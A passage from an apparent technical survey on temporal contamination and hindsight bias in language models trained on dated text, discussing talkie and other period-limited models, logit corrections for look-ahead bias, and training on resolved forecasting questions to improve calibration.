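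Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks to library records that date a whole series by its first year. One series of mineral reports began in 1882, so a later volume that mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed the filter. The journal of the US House of Representatives began in 1789, and one of its volumes discusses the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which an early version of the 1913 model could explain.

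Old books can also contain modern additions. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) warn in *Introducing talkie* about editors' introductions and footnotes, as well as modern documents with the wrong date. They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 and used a classifier to remove documents with anachronisms. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany still reached the model. Modern systems that transcribe scanned pages also sometimes insert modern facts.

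Post-training raises the same problem as it did for the yearly web models. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version of talkie spoke in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues instead limited the answers in their training examples to function words and words from a historical passage. Checking a model against a list of facts wouldn't reveal every kind of contamination, since the model could pick up modern values or expectations without learning about any particular event.

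### Surprise at the future

Researchers have measured how surprising these models find later events, which is easy to mistake for a test of forecasting. The usual measure is

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the description) / length in bytes

The average surprise for the base version of TypewriterLM was 1.24 for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Its surprise grew for events after 1930, particularly those from the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

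These are probabilities of a particular wording, not of the event it describes. For a 100-byte description, the difference between 1.24 and 1.60 bits per byte makes the text about 2³⁶ times less probable, but that figure is not an estimate of how unlikely the event was. A model trained only on text up to 1913 would assign a low probability to a description of the first television broadcast partly because of the word "television".

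*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports Brier scores for talkie, but on questions about the past. The benchmark measures how much probability a model gives to an answer from a real text of 1831–1930 rather than to wrong or anachronistic alternatives. The base version of talkie scored 0.1574. A "modern twin" with the same design, trained on web pages with the same amount of computation, scored 0.1627, so talkie was slightly better at identifying what someone at the time would have written.

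No published study seems to have measured how well calibrated a dated-text model is on events after its cutoff. Talkie's modern twin is publicly available, and talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers it for controlled comparisons. But comparing the two models' forecasts wouldn't isolate the effect of hindsight, because they learned from different centuries and subjects, and talkie's text is full of scanning errors. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on conventionally transcribed text gave only 30% of the benefit of training on clean text, and simple corrections raised that to about 70%.

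### The missing experiment

Settling the question would require training two models with the same design and cutoff on accounts of the same past events. One would learn from accounts written as the events unfolded, followed by a bare report of the result, and the other from accounts written afterwards. For a bank failure, the first model's training text might describe analysts disagreeing about the bank's rapid lending, and later report that the bank had closed. The second model's text would report that the bank closed after years of reckless lending.

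Each outcome would appear equally often in both corpora, so neither model would have an advantage in recall. The corpora should also cover the same surviving banks, or selective reporting would differ between them. The researchers would then test both base models on new banks by measuring the probabilities they assign to possible continuations.

If the second model gave much higher probabilities of failure to banks with rapid lending than the first did, the researchers would know right away that the retrospective accounts had caused the difference. In the invented crisis example, a model would learn a probability of 18% from neutral accounts and 67% from retrospective ones. The researchers would need to wait for the outcomes only to tell which model was better calibrated.

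Researchers could train a third model on both kinds of account, with the date of writing at the top of each. If it then gave sensible probabilities in its forecasts, that would suggest models can learn to separate the two kinds of text, and developers could reduce the problem by labelling documents rather than discarding them.

Much of the material already exists in news archives, which hold day-by-day reports, and in Wikipedia, which keeps its old versions. Training one DatedGPT model took about 2,000 A100 GPU-hours, so a university could train a pair of that size. Finding enough matched text would be harder. The researchers could give both models the same general text and vary only the accounts of selected events, but this would probably make the effect smaller.

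A small model might also fail to show a difference because it can't use warning signs at all. The researchers would have to check that the model trained on contemporaneous accounts gave higher probabilities when a sign was present. A version that needs less compute would follow Zhang and Stadie's twin experiment and train two copies of an existing base model, one on each kind of account. That would measure only the effect of additional hindsight text, since the base model would already have been trained on plenty of it.

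### Adjusting probabilities as the model writes

Training a leading model again for every cutoff would cost far too much. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model unchanged and correct its probabilities with two small ones. They train one small model on what the large model should forget, such as news from after 2010, and the other on what it should keep. For each possible next token,

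adjusted probability ∝ P × (q / p)^α

Here P is the large model's probability, p comes from the small model trained on the material to forget, q comes from the other small model, and α sets the strength of the correction. The adjusted values are then scaled to add up to 1. If the small models give a token the same probability, its ratio is 1 and the correction has no effect on it. If p is high and q is low, the token becomes less likely.

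Suppose a large model is asked which company a drug maker will buy next year, and it gives 60% to the real target and 40% to a rival. The "forget" model gives the target 50% and the "keep" model gives it 5%. With α = 1, the target's odds fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × (0.05/0.95) ÷ (0.5/0.5) ≈ 0.08, so its probability falls from 60% to about 7%.

Merchant and Levy tested the method on 41 large mergers that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model could recall but a smaller one mostly could not. They set the date in the prompt to the end of the year before the deal and asked the large model which companies the buyer might consider. With the method applied, the model named the real target significantly less often. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell only from 77.9% to 77.6%. A cruder version, which forbids the tokens on which the small models differ most, lowered the score to 75.1%.

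The method is sensitive to formatting. If one small model predicts a company's name after "1." and the other predicts a ticker symbol, the difference between their predictions has little to do with memory. Merchant and Levy say that researchers may have to retune the small models carefully for each kind of answer.

They didn't test calibration, and the formula gives reason for caution. In the drug company example, raising α from 1 to 2 lowers the target's probability from 7% to 0.4%. Both settings would stop the model from naming the target, but the two forecasts are very different, and a test of forgetting can't show which is right. The cruder version is worse for calibration because it gives forbidden answers a probability of zero, so the forecast has the highest possible error if a forbidden answer is correct.

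The merger test also concerned specific facts. Removing later news wouldn't remove overstated foreseeability, because it isn't a fact with a date. In principle, one small model could instead learn from retrospective accounts and another from contemporaneous accounts of the same events. The difference between the models might then be used to correct the weight given to warning signs. Nobody seems to have tried this.

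### Training on real outcomes

Another approach is to have a model forecast many resolved questions and reward it with a proper score, such as the negative of the Brier score, which favours honest probabilities. This could correct overstated foreseeability directly, because the outcomes include the quiet periods that writers ignore. In the crisis example, a model that forecast 67% would get a higher average reward by moving towards 18%.

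Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) review early attempts in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. In one, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 10,000 Polymarket questions, and its Brier score improved from 0.214 to about 0.197. Lee and colleagues warn that if a model is trained this way for too long, its forecasts may drift towards 0% and 100%. Each event either happened or didn't, so once the model can recognise a training question, the best answer to it is always 0% or 100%. Stopping the training early is one remedy.

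Prediction market forecasts are a less noisy training target than outcomes. If an event has a true probability of 60%, the squared difference between its outcome and that probability averages 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4). For a market price that is off by 10 percentage points, the squared difference is only 0.01. Outcomes become the better guide when there are many similar events. With more than 24, the average outcome is typically closer to the true probability than prices that are all off by 10 points in the same direction. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest using prices for rare kinds of events, outcomes for common ones, and sometimes both.

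Market prices are also better training targets for events the model may remember. If the market gave an event a 60% chance at the time, a model that remembers it happened and answers 100% would lose reward. However, a model trained only on prices would copy the market's mistakes.

### Why remembered outcomes spoil the training

A model trained to predict outcomes does best on past events by repeating what it remembers. If it already gives 98% to an event that happened, its squared error is 0.0004, and better reasoning can reduce that only to zero. If it gave 50%, the error would be 0.25, and learning to use the evidence could reduce it much more. Lee and colleagues conclude that training on remembered events does little to reward searching for information or reasoning about it.

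The training could also do harm. It rewards the model for being confident about outcomes it remembers, and the model might then be just as confident about new events, where it has nothing to remember. If it has to explain its forecasts, it could learn to write plausible arguments for outcomes it already knows. That would be an artificial form of hindsight bias, though nobody seems to have measured it.

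Events after a model's cutoff are as scarce for training as they are for testing. A model trained on economic forecasts from a boom may also do badly in a recession. There are more usable events for older models, but these models are weaker and know less about recent conditions.

Lee and colleagues propose, among other things, training on past events that models remember poorly, particularly comparisons. For example, a model may know two research papers well without knowing which of their ideas did better on a benchmark. They cite Wen and colleagues, who trained a system on 7,000 pairs of such ideas. It then picked the better-performing idea in 77% of 1,500 pairs from after the cutoff, while existing systems without this training did no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues note that it is an open question whether such training improves forecasts of elections or wars.

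They also suggest comparing companies with similar backgrounds. This now looks risky because, in Ye's tests, DeepSeek v4-flash had usually memorized companies' later revenue. Researchers would have to check what each new model has memorized before choosing its training questions.

Their other proposal is to invent outcomes. In March 2024, SpaceX's third Starship launch succeeded. A training example might say that it failed, and include real news articles up to some earlier date and invented ones after that. The model would have to rely on the articles because its memory would give the wrong answer. To keep the mixture realistic, the researchers would pick a date when the outcome was uncertain and use the model's own forecast to decide how often to invent a failure.

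This method could teach a model to read evidence, but it is a doubtful way to teach calibration. If the model gives a launch a 60% chance of success when the true chance is 80%, launches in the training examples will succeed 60% of the time and reinforce the mistake. The invented articles are also a problem because their writer knows the outcome. Lee and colleagues give the example of an article reporting "engine test anomaly signals" before a failed launch. Real launches often have such anomalies and still succeed. If the invented anomalies mostly precede failures, the model will learn to overestimate how well anomalies predict failure, as it might from hindsight text.

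### Calibration before and after

The evidence that training on outcomes improves calibration is encouraging but narrow. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), training a model to forecast disruptions from news reduced its expected calibration error from 0.174 to 0.053. *Do Your Own Research* found a much smaller improvement, about 0.06, on a wider range of questions.

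Disruptions were more frequent where the trained model gave them a higher probability, so it doesn't seem to have achieved its low calibration error just by repeating the base rate.

Training on outcomes can correct overconfidence whether it came from hindsight text, post-training or the wording of the questions, so these results don't show what caused the original errors. Platt scaling likewise corrects probabilities without explaining why they were wrong. To test whether training on outcomes corrects overstated foreseeability in particular, researchers could measure how much a warning sign changes the forecast before and after training, on subjects that the training questions didn't cover.

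The choice of questions matters as much as the reward. If developers generate questions from articles written after a crisis, the warning sign will appear in the questions whenever writers chose to mention it. A model rewarded with a proper score would then learn to answer 67% in the crisis example, the same wrong probability it could have learned from the articles.
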